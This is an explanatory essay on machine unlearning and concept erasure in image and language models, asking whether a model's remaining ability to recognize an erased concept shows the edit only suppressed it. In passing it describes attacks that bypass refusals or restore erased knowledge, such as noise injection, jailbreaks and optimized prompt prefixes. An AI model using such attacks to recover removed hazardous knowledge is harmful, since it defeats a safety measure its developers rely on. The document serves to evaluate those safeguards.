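# What a model's remaining ability to recognize a concept shows about whether unlearning worked

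## What unlearning changes, and what recognizing, producing and storing mean

Machine unlearning means changing an AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen data, fact or concept. When the model is an image generator and the target is, for example, an object or a painter's style, researchers call it concept erasure. The usual check is to ask the model for the target and look at the output. An edited model can pass that check and still handle the target quite well when it comes up in another way.

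In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods for erasing concepts from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The thirteen concepts they tried to remove included churches. They masked out the middle of pictures of the erased concepts and had the edited models fill the gap. Even after erasure by a method that had stood up well to prompts designed to trick it, the model filled in recognizable versions of the erased concepts. Adding extra random noise at each step of image generation could also bring back churches where two attacks designed for the purpose had failed.

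Church may be an unusually hard concept to erase. *EAR* (2025), which presents an erasure method for a different kind of image generator, describes it as a category known to be hard to remove from Stable Diffusion models. Completing a half-hidden church may also take less knowledge of churches than it seems to, since the visible half shows much of what the hidden half should look like.

### Why people want models to forget

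Some of the pressure for unlearning is legal, because models trained on web scrapes can memorize personal details and copyrighted text, and privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR give people a right to have their data deleted. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, a decision that OpenAI later overturned in court, and that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over their articles. With image generators, the worry is often that they will produce sexual or violent pictures, a reason for erasure given in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025), or reproduce a private face or a copyrighted artwork. The obvious remedy, retraining from scratch without the offending material, is often impractical when the request covers only a small part of the training data, as Sarwar,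 Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*.

Models can also learn dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. Developers mostly deal with this by training models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is safer, because a model that lacks the knowledge can't provide it even when jailbroken. This argument holds only if the knowledge is gone. If the edit merely blocks access to it, unlearning is another form of refusal, though possibly one that is harder to get around.

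### How the models produce text and pictures

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token position. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) writes the final linear step as V = WR + b, where R is the last hidden state and V contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the program uses them to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

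Information can be lost from the output at that final step and still be in the model. Suppose that one direction in the hidden state encodes the answer to a question, and that moving along this direction raises every token's score by the same amount. Softmax cancels an equal shift, so the output probabilities don't change and can't reveal the answer, even though it is still in R. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about the noise in the hidden state, that leakage through the output can fall to zero this way however much information the hidden state holds. Whether this has happened in a given edited model has to be measured.

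This is what suppression means: the edit blocks or diverts the output while the information behind it remains in the model.

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, built around a network called the denoiser. In training, the developers add random noise to pictures and the denoiser learns to predict that noise, usually with a caption as a hint. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the denoiser predict the noise given the user's prompt, removes a little of it, and repeats this a few dozen times until a picture is left. At each step, most programs also run the denoiser without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. This is called guidance, and it makes the picture match the prompt more closely.

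An edit can make a model less likely to generate churches in two ways. It can change what the model generates for the prompt "church", which Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance, or it can make pictures of churches unlikely whatever the prompt, which they call destruction-based removal. Their tests suggest that most existing methods use avoidance, so the model still encodes the concept but weakly steers away from it.

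### The main families of methods

Unlearning methods for language models usually start from two datasets. The forget set contains the material to remove, and the retain set contains material on which the model's behavior should stay the same. Training then minimizes a weighted sum, λ_f·L_f + λ_r·L_r, where L_f is low when the model does badly on the forget set and L_r is low when it does well on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in their choice of L_f.

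Gradient ascent flips the sign of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so each step makes the forget-set text less probable. If pushed too far, it ruins the whole model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced NPO as a drop-in replacement to fix this problem. NPO adapts preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but it drops the better answers and uses the forget-set answers as the worse ones.

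*The WMDP Benchmark* introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU distorts the model's hidden states at chosen layers when the input comes from the forget set, and is designed to leave them unchanged otherwise.

A common approach for image generators is to change how the model responds to a prompt. ESD, the method of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), trains the denoiser so that its prediction for the prompt "church" moves away from churches. UCE (unified concept editing) gets a similar effect without training. It uses a formula to rewrite the weights of the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the image, so that the unwanted word produces something neutral.

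These methods all target either the link between a request and a response or the hidden states in between. None of them compares the edited model with one that never saw the forget set, and the stated goal of concept erasure doesn't require that comparison either. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes an effective technique as one that prevents generation of the target concept and keeps other images at high quality. A model could fully meet that goal and still recognize the erased concept, such as a church.

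### What real ignorance would look like

The natural standard for unlearning is a reference model, meaning a comparable model trained without the forget set. The strictest version, exact unlearning, requires the unlearning procedure to produce the same probability distribution over model weights as retraining on the remaining data. Looser versions allow some difference between the distributions. In a popular one, the probability of any outcome under either procedure can be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus a small δ.

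Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for this, and to call the rest suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal. Their best argument is that many evaluations make a model that refuses everything look more forgetful than one that never learned the material. These evaluations measure how closely an edited model's answers match the true ones and treat a lower score as better. A model that never saw a text often scores above zero because it can still get some answers partly right from context or general knowledge, while a model that refuses everything scores close to zero.

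I would not expect their stricter vocabulary to win, because many requests do not come with a list of training data.

Xu and colleagues note that a fact may come from records that nobody can identify. "Forget Stephen King", one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, could mean his biography, novels, quotations or film adaptations. A reference model for the church case would be a second Stable Diffusion trained on a collection with every church removed. Yoon and colleagues reply that such requests are matters of policy, which need their own names and baselines.

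Three benchmarks come up again and again in this research:

- TOFU has models unlearn the biographies of invented authors, and compares the result with a model retrained without them.
- MUSE uses news articles and books, and tests whether a model can still repeat the text, answer questions about it, or betray that the text was in its training data.
- WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It has no retrained model to compare with.

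MUSE, WMDP and TOFU do not all measure the same ability. MUSE scores the text that a model writes in answer to a question. WMDP shows the right answer next to three wrong ones, so the model only has to pick it out, and blind guessing gets about 25%. TOFU's main score also compares the probabilities that the model gives to right and wrong answers. A claim that a method "works" on all three therefore covers a mixture of producing and recognizing.

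### Four things that "it has forgotten" can mean

Generation, or production, means coming up with the concept or answer from a prompt that does not contain it. Recognition means telling it apart from alternatives when it is shown. Storage is harder to pin down, because nobody can look up a fact in a model's weights the way one looks up a file on a disk. Researchers infer it from what they can read out of the hidden states and from how easily the model learns the material again. That leaves four separate claims:

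1. The model does not produce the concept when asked.
2. The model cannot recognize the concept.
3. The model's hidden states do not carry it.
4. The model's weights give no head start in learning it again.

A question from the MUSE news collection shows how they differ. It asks in what year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. The right answer is 2005, but when Reisizadeh and colleagues put the question to a model unlearned with NPO, it answered 2004.

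The model does not produce the answer to this question. A recognition test would offer it 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2006 and record which it picks, over many such questions, because a single correct answer could be luck. To test the hidden states, a researcher would train a probe, which is a small model, to predict the year from the vectors inside the network. A relearning test would train the unlearned model briefly on other parts of the forget set and check whether it produces 2005 again. If it relearns the answer with less training than a model never trained on it would need, researchers call the difference savings.

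A language model's choice between 2004 and 2005 depends on its hidden states, so if it reliably picks the right year, the hidden states must carry information that separates the right answer from the wrong one. The reverse doesn't hold, because a hidden state can carry information that the output never uses, as in the softmax example. Finding no trace of a fact in the hidden states also doesn't show that it is gone from the weights. An edit might stop the fact from becoming active on ordinary questions but leave the weights a few training steps away from restoring it.

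The claim that a model does not produce a concept can be weak or strong. Most tests use a plain request, such as the word "church". *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* uses a stricter standard and counts an image as forgotten only if the model can no longer generate it with reasonable likelihood by any means. An edited model can easily meet the weaker standard and fail the stricter one.

How much of this matters depends on who might try to recover the removed knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sorts unlearning into three levels: behavioral suppression, weakened internal representations, and true forgetting. Suppression can be enough against people who can only send ordinary prompts. True forgetting would have to hold against someone who has the weights and can inspect or retrain them, which the survey calls an open challenge. Recognition is not a separate level in this scheme,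 although it is often the easiest of the four claims to test, because the test requires no access to the model's internals.

Each test for residual knowledge bears mainly on one claim. Recognition questions test whether the model can still pick out the concept, as do generative classifiers, which use an image generator to find the label that makes a given picture most likely. Probes test for the concept in the hidden states, and relearning tests measure whether the weights still give the model a head start in learning it again. Tests that use partial cues, like the half-hidden church, are harder to classify. The model outputs a picture, which looks like production, but the input already shows part of the church, so these tests fit better with recognition.

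## Setting the baseline: how far recognition exceeds production without any unlearning

Suppose an edited language model can no longer name a certain composer but picks the right name out of four 60% of the time. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the model has some information about the answer. It may have very little, though, and unedited models often behave the same way.

### How much information each task needs

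Picking the right answer from N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits of information. That is 1 bit for a yes/no question, 2 bits for a question with four options, and about 13.3 bits for producing a name that could be any of 10,000. Real answers are not equally likely, so a famous name takes fewer bits than an obscure one, but producing a name usually still takes far more bits than recognizing it in either kind of test.

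A score of 60% on four options carries much less than the full 2 bits. If a model picks the right option with probability p and spreads its errors evenly over the other three, its choices carry this many bits about which option is right:

2 + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/3)

For p = 0.6 this is 2 − 0.44 − 1.16, or about 0.4 bits, which is 3% of the bits needed to produce the name. The formula gives zero at 25% and rises below that. A score of 5% carries about 0.2 bits, because a model can't avoid the right answer so reliably without some information about it.

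A model can score about 60% with quite crude knowledge. Suppose a third of the 10,000 names are Italian, the test draws its wrong options at random, and the model knows only that the composer was Italian. It can rule out the names that aren't Italian and guess among the rest, which gives a score of about 60%. When it has to produce the name, it will be right about once in 3,300 attempts. Knowing that the composer was Italian provides 1.6 bits of information about the name, but the score reflects less than that because it records only the option the model chose, not the ones it ruled out. If all the wrong options were Italian too, the score would fall to 25%.

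So a model can recognize an answer fairly often and almost never produce it without having the complete answer hidden anywhere.

### Recall and recognition in people

People show the same gap. Two articles describe a classic experiment with 10,000 pictures. *Visual memory* puts recognition above 90% after a week, while *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* reports that people could tell which of two pictures they had seen 83% of the time. By the same kind of calculation, 83% on two options is only about a third of a bit per picture. The unseen pictures also looked rather different from the seen ones, so a rough idea of each picture may have been enough.

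*Recognition vs. Recall* (Freund, Brelsford and Atkinson, 1969) tested whether people do better at recognition because they store a memory differently when they expect to have to recall it. Eleven Stanford students learned to pair nonsense syllables with the digits 1 to 9. For one of the lists, they did not know while studying whether the next test would ask them to recall the digit or to choose between two. They did just as well as on lists where they knew, and they still did better at recognition after a standard correction for guessing. The difference therefore arose when they retrieved the digit or used what they had retrieved. As Freund and colleagues point out, remembering that the digit was high is enough to choose between 2 and 8, but helps much less in recalling the exact digit.

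With a different correction for guessing, based on signal detection theory, recall came out ahead of recognition, so even the direction of the gap depended on the choice of correction.

Recall can also exceed recognition without any correction. In *When is recall higher than recognition?*, Tulving (1968) had sixteen students learn 48 word pairs, such as "tooth" and "ache", until they could recall the second word of every pair when given the first, twice in a row. The students then had to pick out the second words from an alphabetical list of 96 words, and on average they missed 4.6 of the 48. Tulving's explanation was that "tooth" was a better cue for the memory of "ache" than "ache" was on its own. On this account, recall cannot exceed recognition when the cues are identical. Comparisons of production and recognition in a model likewise need the same context in both tests, or the result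 will partly reflect the difference in prompts.

### How language models learn and forget facts

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced the gap between recognition and production through training. They invented 150 facts in six areas, including medicine and politics. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then trained models on ten differently worded sentences per fact, using two sizes from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

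The training data contained no questions. In the tests, Davidson and colleagues asked either for the answer ("What is the cure?") or whether a proposed answer was correct, which they call verification. They averaged the verification scores on right and wrong proposals, so guessing scores 50%. Because the facts were invented, a model that never saw them should also score 50%.

All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them, and for a while a model could verify them well above chance while producing almost none. The gap usually closed with more training, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had one at the end. The training loss did not show when the gap opened or closed. Accuracy on control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, stayed close to where it had started, so the models had not simply learned to say yes to anything about Hoibalbali.

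Next, the researchers trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and settled at a higher level, especially in the larger models and in those trained longer on the invented facts.

This experiment involved no unlearning, yet it produced the pattern that people often take as a sign of superficial unlearning. Unlearning usually involves further training, as this experiment did, so it may cause some of the same ordinary forgetting as a side effect. If an edited model can verify a fact but not produce it, the model has kept some information about that fact, but this doesn't show that the edit works by blocking the output.

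In the third experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one. When asked to verify an answer, they accepted the new one but still accepted the old one, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. This is not very surprising, because the new sentences never said that the old answer was wrong. Unlearning methods that teach a model a substitute answer could easily have the same effect, though this experiment did not test any.

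The same researchers also asked commercial models for stock index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, then asked them to verify right and wrong values. Guessing accounts for much of the large raw gaps between verification and production. The last column below gives the score a model would get if it correctly verified everything it could produce and guessed at random on the rest.

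| Model | Produces | Verifies | Expected with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

For five of the six models, random guessing accounts for essentially all of the average gap between recognition and production. GPT 5.4 nano is the exception because it refused most of the production questions on the less widely covered topics. No model refused a verification question, so refusals alone can create a gap.

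The averages may hide real gaps on particular topics. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced 50% of the scores and verified 84%. Knowing half the scores and guessing on the rest would give 75%, though the margins of error are several points wide. The evidence from the invented facts is stronger, because guessing can't explain verification well above 50% when production is close to zero.

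A model's ability to produce a fact also depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 unedited models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering without reasoning first.

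Part of that difference comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four of the others. The comparison with multiple choice is more convincing. Two of the four recall questions reversed the direction of the source text, asking, for example, which band played its first gig at a certain club when the text had started from the band. GPT-5 scored 74% on these and 82.9% on questions in the original direction. When Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, so that the models only had to recognize the right one, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models.

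### When production seems to run ahead

A well-known earlier paper appears to contradict this. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) argues that models can produce things better than they understand them. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, covering tasks such as dialogue, summarization and common sense. The models wrote their own answers, which people rated, and then picked the correct answer from a set of options. On 10 datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at producing answers but worse at choosing them.

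The paradox compares models with people, so a model can fit it and still recognize more than it produces. For example, a model that produced good answers 90% of the time and chose correctly 92% of the time would fit the paradox if people scored, say, 85% and 97%. In the picture experiments, choosing was in fact more accurate than producing, although the two tasks used different models, with Midjourney making the pictures and CLIP and OpenCLIP choosing among them.

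The gap between recognition and production also depends on the task. A question about a cure has one right answer, but an article can be summarized well in many ways. If one in ten of 10,000 possible outputs is acceptable, producing one takes 3.3 bits of information, compared with 13.3 bits if only one is. Test designers can also make recognition easier or harder by changing the wrong options. When West and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick the right summary of an article, it succeeded every time if the wrong summaries were obviously off topic, but 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong.

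Davidson and colleagues also attribute the paradox to a different class of task, but they leave open why the two gaps point in opposite directions. Differences between tasks can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4 could also make mistakes on plain questions. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then judged the same answer to be wrong.

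More recent work has tested models that can both interpret and generate images. For *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that these models can answer with either text or a picture, such as "Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him." On world knowledge, Bagel got 88% right in text and 59% in pictures, GPT-Image-1 got 96% and 68%, and UniWorld-V1 scored about 93% on both. Understanding is not always ahead, since Bagel did better at making a requested change to a picture (76%) than at describing the change (59%).

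Wang and colleagues then retrained three of these models on about 100 items, including deliberately false ones such as calling a banana an apple. Training a model to give the new answer in text barely changed what it drew, and vice versa. If a model's drawing and naming rely on partly separate knowledge, concept erasure can remove the knowledge used for drawing, rather than just hide it, and still leave naming intact.

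The design of these models probably contributes to the separation. *GIR-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for them, attributes the separation to the narrow connection in many models between the language model and the part that generates images. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), many of them also encode images differently for understanding and for generation, since understanding relies more on meaning and generation needs more visual detail.

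### Comparing with a model that never learned

Because a gap between recognition and production has so many ordinary causes, its size alone is weak evidence of whether unlearning worked. It is more useful to compare the gap with that of a reference model that never learned the concept. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* and found that they were quite different from edited models.

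The reference models were versions of Stable Diffusion trained on images in dozens of artistic styles, but not those of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. When prompted for a Van Gogh, they produced pictures in a consistent but wrong style, with wavy backgrounds and a lot of brown and blue. Models trained from different random starting points gave similar results. Models edited with ESD and EDiff to remove Van Gogh's style mostly produced pictures with no particular style. The edits were nearly perfect by the benchmark's own measure, because a classifier failed to detect Van Gogh's style in 100% of the pictures with ESD and 98% with EDiff.

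Cho and colleagues devised a measure called FADE to quantify the difference between the reference model and the edited model. It takes outputs from the reference model and calculates, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable they are under that model than under the edited one. It then makes the reverse comparison for outputs from the edited model and adds the two results. FADE is zero if the models behave identically. Diffusion models can't easily calculate the probability of an image, so the researchers estimated it from the denoiser's errors.

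For Van Gogh's style, two reference models trained from different starting points had a FADE of 1.9 between them. The unedited model, which had learned the style, scored 108 against a reference model. Editing raised the score to 209 with ESD and 328 with EDiff, so both edits moved the model further from one that had never learned the style.

The language models gave similar results. When asked about the profession of an invented author's father, the reference models gave plausible answers such as dermatologist or photographer, and models with different starting points favored many of the same ones. Some of the edited models kept repeating a single word, and one answered that it didn't know about the subject.

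FADE measures whether a model behaves like a reference model that never learned the concept, not how much it still knows. A high score means that the two behave differently, but the model may not have kept the knowledge, since one that has broken down and repeats a single word also scores high. Here, the unedited model could still paint a Van Gogh, but it was closer to the reference model than the edited ones were.

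A comparison with a reference model can still mislead if the test questions or answers are poorly chosen. TOFU's main score compares the edited model with a reference model, but only on a fixed set of reworded answers. In one case, gradient ascent improved this score from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 is ideal, but the model still gave the original answers word for word in the examples that Cho and colleagues show.

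The simplest baseline for recognition comes from giving the edited model and the reference model the same questions. If the edited model scores 60% on four-option questions and the reference model scores 55%, training on the forget set accounts for at most a few points of the edited model's score. If the reference model scores 27%, there is a gap of 33 points to explain. General knowledge and shortcuts in the wording of the options can lift a reference model well above the 25% expected from guessing. Training several reference models from different starting points shows how large a difference could arise by chance.

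### When nobody can train a reference model

If retraining is too expensive but the developer added the unwanted material in a late round of training, a copy saved before that round can serve as the reference model.

Otherwise the best substitute is probably a set of similar items that the model is very unlikely to have learned. These could be obscure or invented painters when testing a painter's style, or events from after the training data ends when testing facts. The questions should have the same format, and the wrong options should be equally hard to rule out. If the edited model does no better on the erased items than on these, there is little reason to think it still recognizes them. The model's score on the erased items before the edit is the upper end of the scale.

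A second control is to train the original model on unrelated material for about as long as the unlearning took, as Davidson and colleagues did. This shows how much recognition survives ordinary forgetting. If an unlearning method leaves about as much recognition, it has removed no more than the unrelated training did.

It also helps to try the method on invented facts, which the experimenter first teaches the model and then removes. The expected score for a model that doesn't know the facts is then known, such as 50% on yes/no questions. This tests the method, but the result may not carry over to a concept like "church" that occurs throughout the training data.

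These substitutes are weaker than a reference model, partly because two sets of items are never equally hard. Researchers could check how well the substitutes work on TOFU, where true reference models are available. Until then, someone with only a set of unfamiliar items can say that an edited model recognizes the erased concept better than things it never learned, but can't say exactly how much of that advantage is left over from the training the edit was supposed to undo.

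## Asking the model to recognize: choices, yes/no questions and pictures

Most tests of recognition in edited language models use multiple-choice questions, often the ones in WMDP. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) describes the standard procedure. The prompt contains the question, four options labeled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The tester compares the scores the model gives the four letters as its next token and counts the highest as its choice. Because the model doesn't write an answer, it can't refuse or go off topic. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, and the paper treats accuracy close to that as successful unlearning.

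Looking only at the highest score can miss information in the other scores, so the same paper also trains a small classifier to predict the right answer from the edited model's output scores. If the classifier does better than 25% on new questions, the scores still contain information about the answer, even if the model's own choice is usually wrong.

A model's choice often depends on the position of the options, so testers should shuffle them. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested ten questions about claims from scientific papers, with the four options in all 24 possible orders. The model got 227 of the 240 versions right before unlearning and 114 (47.5%) afterward. A model that always picked the same letter would score exactly 25%, so a habit of that kind can't explain the result. Ten questions is a small sample, but the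 model seems to have kept some ability to recognize the claims.

### Getting the right answer from the options alone

A model can pick the right answer from the options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options, where chance is 25%; 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, where chance is 10%; and 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where chance is 50%.

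Wrong options written by a language model seem to make it easier to pick the right answer without seeing the question. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a model, the options alone were enough to get 61% of the questions right.

These scores come from a model trained to find such clues. Without that training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that is also given the question may not use the clues at all. The scores after training show how much the options reveal, which may be more than an edited model uses.

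Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found a similar problem with multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have known the answers. After training on some of the questions, it did significantly better on others it had not seen. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to spurious correlations in the benchmark.

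If the options contain clues, 25% is the wrong target for unlearning. The simplest control is to remove the question and give the edited model only the options. If the model scores 60% with the question and 35% without it, only the 25-point difference depends on the question.

Better wrong options also help. For a question about a composer, they should be composers from the same country and period, and no option should stand out by its length or detail. The tester can also collect plausible wrong answers by asking the model the question many times without options. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) builds its candidate lists this way, but then reads the model's hidden states instead of asking it to choose.

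Even with well-made options, a model can pass by ruling out the wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B difficult mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with and without options. Agreement between the two results was only 0.26 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model answered correctly only when it had options. Mathematics probably exaggerates the effect, because a solver can test each option, which isn't possible for a question such as where a stranger was born.

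### Yes/no questions

A yes/no test presents one candidate at a time, so the model can't compare candidates. For example, the tester asks whether Verdi wrote a certain opera, and separately whether Puccini did. Half of the candidates should be right, which makes the chance level 50%. A model that always says yes also scores 50% on average, because it accepts every right candidate and every wrong one. Testers should therefore report the scores on right and wrong candidates separately.

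Chandak and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which a model passes a question only if it accepts the right answer and rejects all the wrong ones. With four candidates, a model that says yes at random with probability y passes with probability y(1 − y)³, which is at most about 10.5%. On the MATH problems, the model passed about 50% of the questions under this rule and solved about 52% without options. But the agreement between the two results, measured by Scott's π, was just 0.43, so the questions it passed were partly different from the ones it solved.

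The mix of true and false statements can change how well unlearning appears to have worked. Paul and colleagues wrote two sets of questions about the same scientific claims and used only one set for unlearning. They used gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Afterward, the model got 68 of the 101 true/false questions wrong in the set used for unlearning and none of the 101 wrong in the other set. They conclude that the model had unlearned particular questions rather than the claims behind them.

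A bias toward one answer could explain much of this. In the paper's sample questions, the first statement about a claim is true and the second is an altered, false version. If the two sets follow that pattern, a model that had merely learned to answer "false" would do badly on the first set and perfectly on the second. When Paul and colleagues used the second set for unlearning, the results reversed, as they would with a bias toward "true". The model got 50 of 101 questions wrong in the second set and 1 of 101 in the first.

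Some edited models also stop following the instructions. In *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness*, Wei and colleagues (2025) let models answer yes, no or unknown, and had to add an "other" category for replies that were none of these. Counting such replies as wrong would treat a failure to answer as ignorance.

### Comparing the likelihood of whole answers

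Testers can also leave out the options and calculate how likely the model finds each complete answer. They give it the question q, add a candidate answer a, and sum the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

log P(a | q) = Σ log P(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The candidate with the highest total probability counts as the model's choice, so random guessing is correct 25% of the time with four candidates. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied. An answer of four tokens with a probability of 50% each has a total probability of about 6%, which is lower than that of a one-token answer with a probability of 10%. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens corrects for this but can favor long names, whose later tokens are easy to predict from the first.

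Models also give famous names a high probability as answers to almost any question. To correct for this, the tester can calculate each answer's log probability with and without the question and use the difference, log P(a | q) − log P(a). This serves the same purpose as removing the question from a multiple-choice test.

On the MATH problems, the results of a test of this kind showed almost no agreement with whether the model could solve them (Scott's π of 0.07). Chandak and colleagues suggest that models now get much of their ability from reasoning before they answer, which this test doesn't let them do. The test may work better for facts a model can recall directly.

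The scoring method can also determine whether forgotten knowledge seems to return. Feng and colleagues tested an attack that puts a long, optimized string of tokens before each question to an unlearned model. The attack restored nearly all of the original accuracy when they scored the model by the answer letter it ranked highest, but made little difference when they scored it by the text of the answers.

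The string may supply some of the answers itself. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B until it had memorized the WMDP biology questions, then used the copy to optimize a string on seven of them. When they put this string before the questions, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had neither memorized the questions nor undergone unlearning. A tester who uses such an attack should therefore try the same string on a reference model.

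### Failing with the knowledge intact

If an edited model's multiple-choice score falls to chance, the knowledge may be gone, or the edit may have disturbed how the model picks a letter. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared how the edited models answered WMDP questions with and without options. When there were no options, another model judged whether the reply implied the correct answer.

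| Method | Multiple choice | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 28% | 2% |
| RMU | 27% | 16% |

Both edited models do equally badly on multiple choice, but the RMU model still answered about a sixth of the questions correctly without options, compared with 70% for the original model. If the RMU model had picked those same answers from the options and chosen at random on the rest, it would have scored about 37%. General knowledge can't explain why it scored lower, because that would help on both tests. The judge may have accepted too many free answers, but a stricter one still accepted 12%, which would imply a multiple-choice score of 34%. The free-answer prompts also included two examples of the desired format, which may have helped.

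Fan and colleagues found a likely cause in the scores the models gave the four answer letters. RMU left the scores much as they had been but changed their order. NPO pushed all four down to similarly low levels, while meaningless tokens scored much higher. In one example, the NPO model's free-form answer was "@nate" over and over. Its 28% on multiple choice is therefore weak evidence of what knowledge it retains, because a model in this state would fail almost any question on the subject.

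Tests of other material show that an edit can make a model fail questions whose answers it knows. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put a WMDP example in front of ordinary MMLU questions. A model edited with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU normally and 29.4% with the examples. With a variant of RMU that adds adversarial training, the score fell from 57.5% to 24.6%, which is no better than guessing. Both models still knew many of the answers, because they gave them without the hazardous examples.

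The awkward prompts may explain some of that drop, since the score of a model edited with Ling and colleagues' own method also fell, from 56.6% to 43.0%. In another of their examples, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but after an introduction that mentioned biosecurity, it answered "This is a saaaa".

The wording of the question matters too. Paul and colleagues used gradient difference to unlearn one of two sets of questions about the same claims. Accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on that set, but only from 89% to 88% on the other. The bias on true/false questions probably contributes to this difference, but multiple choice showed a smaller difference in the same direction, with 15% of answers wrong on the first set and 7% on the second. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) calls this problem form-dependent bias, meaning that unlearning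 removes knowledge in the form used in training but leaves it largely intact in other forms.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* reports a strong correlation between the accuracy of unlearned models' written answers and the accuracy of their output scores, and concludes that changes in answer format are generally not hiding knowledge the models still have. This doesn't contradict Fan and colleagues' finding on RMU, because there the scores themselves had changed order.

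Unlearned models can also fail in the more familiar way, recognizing answers that they can't produce. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports the same failure in models that have only been pruned, meaning that some of their weights were deleted to make them smaller. These models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly but fail when they have to answer the same questions without options.

### Scores well below chance

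A model with no information about the answers should score about 25% on questions with four shuffled options, whether it guesses or always picks B. Scores vary by luck, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / n) for n questions. For 100 questions this is 4.3 percentage points, so a score of 12% would be three standard deviations below chance.

Such a score is evidence that the model retains information, which anyone can use to improve their guesses. If the model scores 5% on four-option questions, rejecting its choice and guessing among the other three gives the right answer 32% of the time. A successful edit should therefore bring the score to the level of a reference model, and an edit that pushes it to 5% has gone wrong.

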